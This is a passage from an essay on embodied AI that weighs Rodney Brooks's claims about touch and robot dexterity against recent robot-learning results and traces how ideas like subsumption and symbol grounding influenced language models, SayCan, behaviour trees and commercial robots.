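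Astra wrote down the rules of each unfamiliar environment as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking events and planning its actions. This is close to what the classical researchers had hoped for, except that the model devised the description itself. It favours the rival reading of evolution, in which symbols were the key invention. However, these environments are abstract and change only when the player moves, so a compact set of rules can describe them much better than it could describe a kitchen.

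The record is therefore strong evidence against the dependence claim, and Etzioni's argument in *Intelligence without Robots* that AI research doesn't need robotics has held up better. Brooks concedes a good deal of this in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025). He writes that language models succeeded "with none of the long expected grounding in experience in the real world", and that this made his head spin. But he doesn't think they are close to human intelligence. Fernholz, in *He’s the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, a 2025 New York Times profile, reports that Brooks plans a book on why people won't create intelligence artificially for another 300 years.

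### Brooks on touch

Most of Brooks's 2025 essay is about hands, where he expects the methods behind language models to fail. Tesla and the robot company Figure had announced that they would train humanoid robots on videos of people doing chores. Brooks argues that this won't make the robots dexterous:

1. Neural networks learned to handle speech, images and text only after engineers had put the data into a suitable form. For speech, for example, a program cuts the sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and splits each slice into bands of frequencies.
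2. Engineers could do this because people already had ways to record sounds, pictures and words and send them to someone else. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back.
3. Human dexterity relies heavily on touch. A hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.
4. A robot that learns from video is therefore learning from the wrong data.

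His most vivid evidence comes from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, where a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she drops a match, fails to pick it up from the table, and takes about four times as long.

The demonstration shows how much practised hand movements rely on touch. But the woman did light the match, and she had learned to do it with feeling in her fingers. Someone who had never had that feeling might have learned to depend more on sight. A reader of the essay raised the case of a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's and wouldn't be enough for factory work or nursing. A person without touch can't, for instance, reach into a bag and find the right object without looking.

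The first step of the argument is weaker than the second. Later image networks have worked well with much less built-in structure than the ones Brooks describes, so careful data preparation may matter less. The lack of recordings is a real obstacle, because a network can't learn from data nobody has collected.

Another reader asked why touch should be different from language. Sceptics had long said that language models couldn't master language because they had the wrong kind of data, words without the things they refer to, and the sceptics had been wrong. The same reader suggested that part of the answer is that the internet contains an enormous amount of writing but no similar store of skilled movement.

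Brooks also thinks that robots are learning the wrong thing. Most of them learn a *policy*, which maps the sensor readings at each moment to an action. He suspects that people follow a plan when they use their hands, and use touch to adjust how they carry it out. This is a striking suggestion from someone who became famous for robots that worked without plans, although he imagines the plan as a finite state machine, which he also used to build his early robots.

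### Forecasts and disagreements

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) forecasts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He complains that current training leaves out a robot's weight and the forces on it, which makes an embodied machine merely situated, like a character in a video game. He grants that suction grippers have improved a lot. A suction cup bends to fit whatever it touches, so the controller needs less information about the object.

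In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (mid-2026), Brooks kept to his older forecast that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030. He added that no laboratory had yet shown a robot that could find its way around an ordinary home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps.

Elon Musk expects much faster progress than Brooks does. He said in January 2026 that Tesla would start selling its humanoid to the public by the end of 2027, according to *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so both men have money at stake.

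Other roboticists disagree with Brooks for more specific reasons. Fernholz quotes Chris Paxton, a robotics researcher who rejected the essay's conclusion, and Pras Velagapudi of Agility Robotics, who thinks a general-purpose robot can be worth having without human-level dexterity. Some researchers also say they can add touch sensors, or record a robot's internal readings while a person controls it remotely. Brooks doesn't really dispute this last point. When a reader listed other sensors that might work, he replied that he was arguing only against training with ordinary cameras alone, which makes his argument much narrower than the essay's title.

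### What robots' hands could do by 2026

In 2025, Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, proposed fifteen household challenges for robots, including turning a sock inside out, using a key, peeling an orange and cleaning a greasy pan. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson expected them to take years, but the company Physical Intelligence completed eleven within months.

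Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company trained robots for these challenges. It started with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements, which it had already trained on recordings of many robot tasks. It then trained the model further for each challenge, usually on less than nine hours of new examples. The robots got through a self-closing door, used a key, and made a peanut butter sandwich. Holson had estimated that robots trained on demonstrations were accurate to within 1 to 3 centimetres, which would be far too imprecise for a keyhole.

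On average, though, the robots succeeded in only 52 per cent of attempts. If a robot did five chores in a row at that rate, and the failures were independent, it would complete all five about 4 per cent of the time. Some failures were due to the gripper, not the network. It was too wide to go inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

Physical Intelligence also gave the same further training to an ordinary model of images and text that had no earlier robot training. That model completed none of the challenges and got 9 per cent of the way through them on average, compared with 72 per cent for the robot model, so its training on web data had not taught it how to use a gripper.

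The company's next model, π0.7, appeared in April 2026. Live in the Future reports that this single model matched the company's specialised models at making coffee, folding laundry and assembling boxes. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup* describes an air fryer test in which the success rate rose from 5 to 95 per cent after researchers spent half an hour improving the instructions. The robot could evidently make the necessary movements already. But it couldn't make toast just from being asked to, and needed a person to talk it through the steps.

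### Giving a language model a robot

Language models are good at working out the steps of a task, so researchers have tried putting them in charge of robots. In late 2025 Andon Labs had several models direct a robot vacuum cleaner on errands around an office. *LLM robots can't pass butter* explains that the team chose such a simple robot so that only the high-level decisions would count. Even so, lukaspetersson reports in *Butter-Bench Evaluation* that the best model had a completion rate of 40 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for people.

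The most detailed trials are those of Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*. They gave general language models several robot bodies and several ways to control them. Most of the tests used a simulator, which the team paused while the model was thinking. Controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models could manage fewer than one every two seconds, so without the pauses they would have been at least 200 times too slow. These were the best results on some of the tasks:

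| Robot and method of control | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, with the model choosing each movement | Kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove | 5.5% completed |
| Arm, with a cursor that identifies objects and their distance | Ten of the kitchen tasks | 32% completed, up from 6% without the cursor |
| Humanoid, controlled at the joints | Stand up from a collapsed position | No successes |
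| Four-legged robot, through a program the model wrote | Keep its balance | Nearly 2 seconds, enough to show it was stable |
| Four-legged robot, with a ready-made walking controller | Eleven navigation tasks | 54 out of 100 |
| Real four-legged robot | One loop of an office corridor | No successes |

Claude Mythos Preview was the best model for the first two rows and for navigation. The gains from the cursor suggest that much of its trouble was judging where things were. A compass reading helped with navigation in the same way, while most of the extra visual displays helped little or not at all.

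One mistake on the real robot looks much like the mismatch between symbols and sensors that Brooks warned about. The team had drawn a cross in the middle of the camera image. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a small rubbish bin, reasoned that it was to the left of the cross and therefore out of the way, and walked the robot straight into it. The robot got a leg caught and dragged the bin for a couple of metres. The model had identified the object correctly and given a plausible argument, but it was wrong about where the robot's body would go.

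Berman and colleagues also had the models supervise MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, by accepting, changing or replacing each movement it proposed. On familiar tasks, this worked better than direct control by the language model but worse than MolmoAct alone, because the supervisors kept overruling good movements. On three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do at all, Mythos Preview succeeded a significant part of the time. So general reasoning adds something to trained movements, mainly in new situations.

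Language models are better suited to programming a robot than to steering it. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, describe an August 2025 experiment in which two teams of Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, worked with a robot dog. The team with Claude's help did much better. Backlist's *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (2026) reports that by June 2026 a newer Claude model, working alone, programmed the dog about 20 times faster than the best team had, but the dog still failed to fetch the ball. Similarly, *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that general-purpose agents can handle objects without demonstrations when the task is mostly planning.

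Newer models may do better than these scores suggest. The startup Robocurve reports on the site of the investment firm Y Combinator that Claude Fable 5 completed simple tasks with real robot arms and sometimes beat MolmoAct2, a robot model whose design is public. In *Robot-Use Agents* (September 2026), Isola thinks the old objections about speed, spatial sense and physical understanding are "starting to melt away", but says that robots controlled by language models still perform far worse than dedicated systems.

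### Why hands are still harder

The claim that perception and movement are harder for machines than reasoning has held up so far. In the same year, language models solved nearly every problem on a test of research mathematics but completed about one in twenty kitchen tasks when they had to guide a robot arm themselves.

Moravec's paradox may have explanations other than evolution. Physical Intelligence argues that it is largely about missing data. People don't post instructions for how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody could put it into words. Machines can also practise reasoning more easily than movement. A computer can check a proof in moments and discard a thousand bad ones, while a robot needs real time for every attempt and can't undo mistakes such as breaking a glass.

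If robots mainly lack data, they should improve steadily as companies collect more recordings, even with cameras alone. If Brooks is right about touch, camera-trained robots should stop improving well short of human skill, and adding touch should help much more than adding video. The results so far fit either view, since robots that succeed 52 per cent of the time after a few hours of new data could still improve a lot or be close to their limit.

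### The defence from borrowed grounding

Someone who holds that reasoning depends on perception and movement can argue that language models get their grounding second-hand from the people whose writing they were trained on, much as Harnad does when he accuses the models of cheating. On this view, perception and movement still came before reasoning, but in the people who wrote the text.

The defence fits language models' strengths and weaknesses well, since they do best at what people write about and worst at what people do without describing it. But accepting it means giving up Brooks's claim that engineers have to build a body first, since they can use text in place of sensors.

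The argument that language models borrow their reasoning from people with bodies can be used to explain away almost any success. When a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, it can't have copied the proof, so a defender of the argument has to say that it borrowed the concepts and the habits of reasoning. That is quite plausible, since people wrote the textbooks, but a defender could say it about anything a text-trained model does.

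An experiment could test this defence. Researchers could train one model only on mathematics and computer programs, and another on the same material plus ordinary writing about the physical world. If borrowed experience helps with reasoning, the second model should be clearly better at proving new theorems. Equal performance would count against the defence, although someone could still argue that mathematics itself carries traces of counting and measuring.

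A network that learned to reason without any human writing would be much stronger evidence that perception and movement need not come first. Such a network might start with only the rules of a formal logic, as some Go programs have started with only the rules of the game, then set its own problems and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. The rules would be the only part of its reasoning that came from people.

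Using a robot hand would be another test. If a model can't learn from people the skills they never wrote down, then one trained only on text and ordinary pictures should be clumsy with any new robot hand until it has practised. If it could pick up a match and light it at the first attempt, that would show that people's writing and pictures contain far more about movement than the defence implies.

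## What language models and their robots inherited from the programme

Engineers didn't have to build a body before they built a language model, but the embodied critics may still have influenced the models, or the robots that now use them. Similarity alone doesn't show influence. Grey Walter's manuscript of about 1961 described ranked reflexes much like Brooks's layers, but he never published it, so Brooks can't have taken the idea from it.

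Better evidence of influence would be a citation at the point where designers explain a choice, a person who carried ideas from one field to the other, or a technique that one field took from the other. A citation in a survey of related work counts for less, since researchers often write the survey after finishing the design. A missing citation doesn't rule out influence, because people stop citing ideas that everyone in a field has absorbed.

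### The ancestry of language models

Language models come mainly from work on neural networks and machine translation. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used one recurrent network to turn an English sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and another to turn that list into French. Their system scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures, from 0 to 100, how closely a translation's wording matches human translations. An older statistical system scored 33.3.

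In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues replaced recurrent networks with the transformer, which beat the best earlier English-to-German translation systems by over 2 BLEU points and took much less time to train. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights that could pick up a new task from a few written examples.

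The two translation papers cite work on neural networks, translation and related language tasks, but neither cites Brooks or Harnad. The GPT-3 paper cites a work from the grounding tradition, *Experience Grounds Language* by Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in a discussion of limitations. There the researchers concede that their model, which they built from text, has no experience of video or physical interaction.

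In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks wrote that his work "isn't connectionism", the name at the time for research on neural networks. Connectionists densely connected many similar units, while each of Brooks's machines was different and had few connections to the others. Connectionists also hoped that representations would arise in their networks by themselves. Brooks did not, because he thought representations were unnecessary and existed only in the mind of the observer. The maps that researchers have since read out of language models favour the connectionists on this point.

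Brooks was also critical of the field's later successes. In a 2017 postscript, he called machine learning a bandwagon and complained that its new recruits neither understood nor cared how their narrow field fitted into a bigger picture of intelligent systems.

The origins of language models fit better with the route that Turing chose for practical reasons in 1948. Brooks's *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* reprints Turing's list of subjects for a machine without a body: games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Language models grew out of work on translation and are now also very good at mathematics.

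Turing also proposed what he called cultural search, the idea that people learn largely from the culture around them. Brooks wrote in 2011 that embodiment and cultural search had been the basis of his work for 25 years. Training a model on the internet resembles this loosely at most, because although the model learns from an enormous amount of culture, Brooks meant a robot that learns by interacting with people.

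### Language research that looked beyond text

The embodied critics had more influence on researchers who wanted to connect language with perception and action. In 2011 Stefanie Tellex and colleagues at MIT built a system that let a robotic forklift follow spoken-style commands, such as putting a certain pallet on a truck. The system learned from examples how likely each phrase was to correspond to a particular object, place or movement, and it looked for the combination that best fitted the whole command. Tellex had trained with Deb Roy of the MIT Media Lab, whose robots linked words to what they saw and did. Roy explicitly took up Harnad's symbol grounding problem, which therefore influenced this work through people as well as citations.

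Bisk and colleagues proposed a general direction for such research. They sorted language learners by how much of the world they have access to, and called the levels *world scopes*:

1. **Corpus.** The learner gets a limited collection of texts, often with notes by linguists.
2. **Internet.** It gets text on the scale of the web.
3. **Perception.** It also gets pictures, sound or touch, which should help it judge whether a car will fit through a tunnel.
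4. **Embodiment.** It can also act. Bisk and colleagues thought a learner that had only watched videos would probably fail to say whether a paper or a ceramic plate makes a better frisbee, because it had never thrown anything.
5. **Social.** It talks to people and finds out what its words do to them.

Researchers also checked whether a learner could succeed at a task without perceiving anything, since a task that can be done that way doesn't test perception. Some tasks that supposedly required vision had turned out to be solvable without it.

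Bisk and colleagues also argued that progress from text alone was slowing. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, models with 1.5, 8.3 and 17 billion weights all scored below 68 per cent, and GPT-3, with ten times as many weights as the largest of these, gained only another 8 points. But GPT-3 scored 86 per cent when the prompt included a few examples of the task. Later models answered questions like the one about frisbees, so the forecast was wrong. This shows that text contained far more about the physical world than Bisk and colleagues expected, but not that learning from perception is useless.

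They cite Harnad's 1990 paper in arguing for perception. In arguing for embodiment, they cite the developmental psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, and Smith's later work on what AI researchers could learn from babies. These citations support the choice of levels, so they show that the earlier work influenced it.

The list includes none of Brooks's papers, but it does include Baxter, an industrial robot made by one of his companies, as an example of hardware that researchers could now afford.

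### SayCan

A language model that knows how people clean up spills may still give a robot useless advice. It might suggest a vacuum cleaner when there isn't one in the room. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, dealt with this by giving the model a fixed list of skills that their robot had already learned, such as "find a sponge". For each skill, the system multiplies two numbers:

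score = P(the skill is a useful next step | instruction) × P(the skill will succeed | present situation)

The first number comes from the probability the language model assigns to the skill's description as the next step of an answer. The second comes from a *value function*, a network that estimates future reward from the camera image. In training, the robot got a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the estimate is roughly a probability of success.

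Suppose someone says they have spilled a drink, and the sponge is not yet in view. With made-up numbers, the choice looks like this:

| Skill | Useful next step | Will succeed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

The language model's score alone would send the robot to pick up a sponge it can't see. The combined score makes the robot find one first. The system then adds "find a sponge" to the text and scores every skill again. With the sponge in front of the camera, picking it up might score 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, the highest of any skill. The process ends when "done" gets the highest score. Google's *Towards Helpful Robots* points out that a person can look at the two numbers separately to see why the robot chose a step.

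Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, it chose a correct sequence of skills 84 per cent of the time and carried out the instruction 74 per cent of the time. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 per cent.

The value functions raised the robot's planning success rate from 67 to 84 per cent. That halved the errors, but it is a smaller gain than the near doubling of performance that Ahn and colleagues describe. The benefit was much larger on 11 instructions that depended on the robot's current situation, where the planning success rate rose from 18 to 64 per cent. Without the language model, a robot that received the whole instruction directly completed none of the tasks.

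They cite Bender and Koller's octopus paper, the first work in their reference list, when they explain why language models need help from a robot. So the argument about form and meaning did influence how they described the problem.

For its solution, SayCan cites the psychologist James Gibson, who used the word *affordance* for what an animal's surroundings allow it to do. An adult can sit on a chair, for example, but a newborn can't. Gibson had also influenced the embodied critics. SayCan cites work by Oudeyer's group on robots that set their own goals, but nothing by Brooks or Harnad.

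They also cite Leslie Kaelbling, who had designed a language for stating the priorities of behaviours like Brooks's. But they cite her later research on planning, which did not use that method.

SayCan's skills resemble Brooks's activity producers, since each turns camera images into movement without a central model of the room. But Brooks's activity producers run side by side, while SayCan picks one skill, waits for it to finish and picks another. In this respect it is closer to Shakey, whose planner also chose from a list of named actions and checked the conditions for each. SayCan replaces the handwritten conditions with learned estimates, and uses a language model instead of logic to work out the order.

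If a skill fails despite its high value, SayCan still adds it to the text as a completed step and can't easily recover, whereas Shakey's PLANEX program checked the model after every action.

### Slow and fast networks

In 2023 Google DeepMind combined language and movement in a single network, RT-2, which it called a vision-language-action model. It trained the network on robot recordings together with pictures and text from the web. DeepMind turned movements into codes that the network could produce as it produces words. Each direction of movement has 256 levels. If the hand can move up to 10 centimetres either way in one step, for example, each level covers about 0.08 centimetres.

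Large networks are slow, so several companies now put a small, fast one underneath. The robot company Figure described such a design, Helix, in February 2025. A network with 7 billion weights interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second and passes a list of numbers to a network with 80 million weights. The smaller network sends movement commands to the robot 200 times a second. In January 2026 Figure added a third network below these, which handles balance and runs 1,000 times a second.

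This looks rather like Brooks's layers, but Figure calls the large network System 2 and the small one System 1, names that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous for slow and fast human thinking. Unlike Brooks's lower layers, which did something sensible by themselves, Helix's small network needs the large one to specify the task. Figure also trained the two networks together, while Brooks finished each layer before starting the next.

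The closest precedent for putting a slow language model above fast controllers is the hybrid robots of the 1990s, which had a planner in that position. Roboticists generally know about those robots, so some influence is likely. But anyone who connected a slow model to motors would soon find they needed something faster in between, so the layering alone is weak evidence of where the idea came from.

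A newer approach draws even less on Brooks. Isola, who names SayCan among its forerunners, describes language models as puppeteers that run in the cloud and use a robot as they would use a calculator. The same model could control a car or a factory arm, and the robot would need no new sensors, motors or computer. Brooks argued that intelligence depends on a close fit between a particular body and its controller. The puppeteer approach is closer to Turing's 1948 proposal, in which a computer of "immense size" would control a robot from a distance.

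### Learning from experience

The most prominent recent argument for learning through interaction comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get more reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people is unlikely to produce superhuman ability in many important fields, because new theorems and inventions are not in existing data. They say that an agent that never tests its ideas against the world will become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge", however clever it is.

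They want agents to learn continuously over months or years, instead of starting afresh with each conversation. The agents should act on the world directly, through software, instruments or robots, and plan by predicting the consequences of their actions. Above all, their rewards should come from those consequences. For example, the reward for a cake recipe should depend on how the cake tasted to somebody who baked it, rather than on whether an expert who read the recipe thought it looked good.

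A single measurement makes a poor goal, so Silver and Sutton suggest a second network that chooses and combines measurements to suit the user. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the network would adjust the mixture according to how satisfied the user is. Silver and Sutton accept that this doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what people want.

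The best evidence in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This supports the paper's claim that experience can take a system beyond human examples. But a proof checker gives quick and exact feedback, which a robot or a health adviser rarely gets.

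Much of this sounds like Brooks. Silver and Sutton point out that animals have no special channel for language and communicate through the same senses and muscles they use for everything else. Yet their 45 references include nothing by Brooks or Harnad. They cite the history of reinforcement learning, including Sutton's work from 1988 and 1990, programs that mastered backgammon and Go, and research on curiosity that began separately from Oudeyer's.

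They also disagree with Brooks on important points. They want agents to build models of the world and plan with them, and they count mathematics and computer use as experience. Their position is closer to Etzioni's argument for software environments in *Intelligence without Robots*, although they don't cite him either.

In the clearest early contact, it was behaviour-based robotics that borrowed a method from reinforcement learning. Around 1991 Connell, who had programmed Herbert, worked with Sridhar Mahadevan at IBM on a robot that learned to push boxes by reinforcement learning. They gave the learning some structure by dividing the task into separate behaviours, as Brooks would have done, and found that the robot learned better this way than when it treated the task as a whole.

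The embodied critics may also have had a more diffuse influence by encouraging researchers to think in terms of agents. In a set of slides, Sutton describes AI as moving reluctantly towards experience, and counts the idea of an agent as the first step. In the 2003 edition of their standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig mention the "situated" movement as part of the renewed interest in whole agents, though they give more prominence to Soar, a program that Newell helped to create. Developers who now speak of AI agents may owe the critics a little, but it is hard to measure how much.

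### How "grounding" came to mean citing a document

The programme's most widespread legacy in the language-model business is probably the word "grounding", though its meaning has changed. When a software company says that a chatbot's answers are grounded, it usually means that the chatbot looked up documents and based its answers on them.

The word "grounding" already had more than one meaning. Psychologists who studied conversation, unlike Harnad, used it for the way two people establish what they both know. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) finds that language researchers had come to use it for almost any link between text and some other data. That use covered tables and databases, so it could also cover encyclopaedia articles.

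By the late 2010s researchers were building "knowledge-grounded" chatbots, which took facts from sources such as Wikipedia. In 2022 Google turned this idea into a measurement for its chatbot LaMDA. Among answers that made claims about the world, *groundedness* was the share that an authoritative source supported. If 80 of a chatbot's 100 answers make such claims and sources support 60 of those, its groundedness is 75 per cent. A few months later, Google researchers used "grounding" in SayCan to refer to whether a robot could carry out a step. Companies then adopted the earlier sense, of drawing on sources, for products that search the web or a customer's files before answering.

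Grounding in the commercial sense has almost nothing to do with Harnad's problem. A chatbot that copies the height of the Eiffel Tower from a reliable page gives a grounded answer in that sense, even if it couldn't recognise the tower in a photograph. A robot that can pick out and handle pears may have a grounded word for them in Harnad's sense without having consulted a document. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), his paper on ChatGPT, Harnad rejects the idea of indirect experience and writes that "there is only direct experience or words". A retrieved document just gives the chatbot more words, like another page of the Chinese dictionary.

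The commercial sense of "grounding" is still useful, because a reader can check a source. But someone who hears that a company has grounded its model may wrongly think the company has solved the problem Harnad raised.

Some researchers want to change the meaning of "grounding" again. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, objects that most attempts at grounding add pictures or video but leave the way a model learns much the same. Schlangen argues that a community's standards ground its language, and that speakers can dispute those standards as well as follow them. Like Gubelmann's theory, this makes meaning depend on what speakers do together. It is further from Harnad's robots but requires more of a machine than a link to a document.

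### Vacuum cleaners, factory arms and robot software

The programme's influence on commercial robots is easier to trace. Brooks founded iRobot in 1990 with Colin Angle, who had helped him build Genghis, and Helen Greiner, another MIT graduate. Joseph Jones, who led the early work on the Roomba, had also worked in the MIT laboratory and later wrote a textbook on behaviour-based programming. The first Roomba ran on simple behaviours of this kind, a method that came from the programme.

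Brooks's next company, Rethink Robotics, sold Baxter, a two-armed factory robot that a worker could train by moving its arms. Matthew Williamson, who had worked on Cog's arms at MIT, was one of the inventors on a Rethink patent for training industrial robots. Baxter's arms, like Cog's, had a spring between each motor and its joint. The spring gives way when the arm bumps into something, and the amount it stretches shows how hard the arm is pushing. This made the robot safer to work beside but less precise. Rethink closed in 2018, but many university laboratories had bought a Baxter, which is how the robot came to appear in Bisk and colleagues' reference list.

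A less obvious line runs through video games. Many robots now use *behaviour trees*, which state the order of priority explicitly. A cleaning robot might have this list:

1. If the battery is low, go and recharge.
2. If the bumper is pressed, back away.
3. Otherwise, clean the floor.

A behaviour tree starts again from the top many times a second and does the first thing that applies. This solves a problem Brooks reported with his own system, where the priorities existed only in the wiring. Michele Colledanchise and Petter Ögren showed that behaviour trees can reproduce his subsumption architecture as a special case.

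That proof shows a similarity, and the history also suggests some influence. Behaviour trees became popular after the 2004 game Halo 2, whose programmer Damian Isla had worked on layered control for animated creatures in Bruce Blumberg's group at MIT. Blumberg was a former student of Pattie Maes, who had worked with Brooks on the walking robot that learned. Roboticists later took the technique from games. Nobody has shown that Isla got the idea of behaviour trees from subsumption, but he worked among people who knew subsumption well.

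When the researchers describe their own influence, they mostly discuss robots. Brooks writes that embodied AI is "having its moment in the sun" and that he has spent his career on it. Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive, discussed Brooks's essay in January 2026 and cited a 2024 history of the field by Shaoshan Liu and Shuang Wu. The history traces many of the field's ideas to *Intelligence Without Representation*. Liu and Wu say that an embodied system should avoid elaborate built-in logic, keep adapting, and let its surroundings shape how it thinks. They knew of no commercial system that did all three.

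Such histories show that people now regard Brooks as a founder, but they are weaker evidence of his influence than a citation by the engineers who made the design choices. The success of language models astonished Brooks, and he claimed no share in it.
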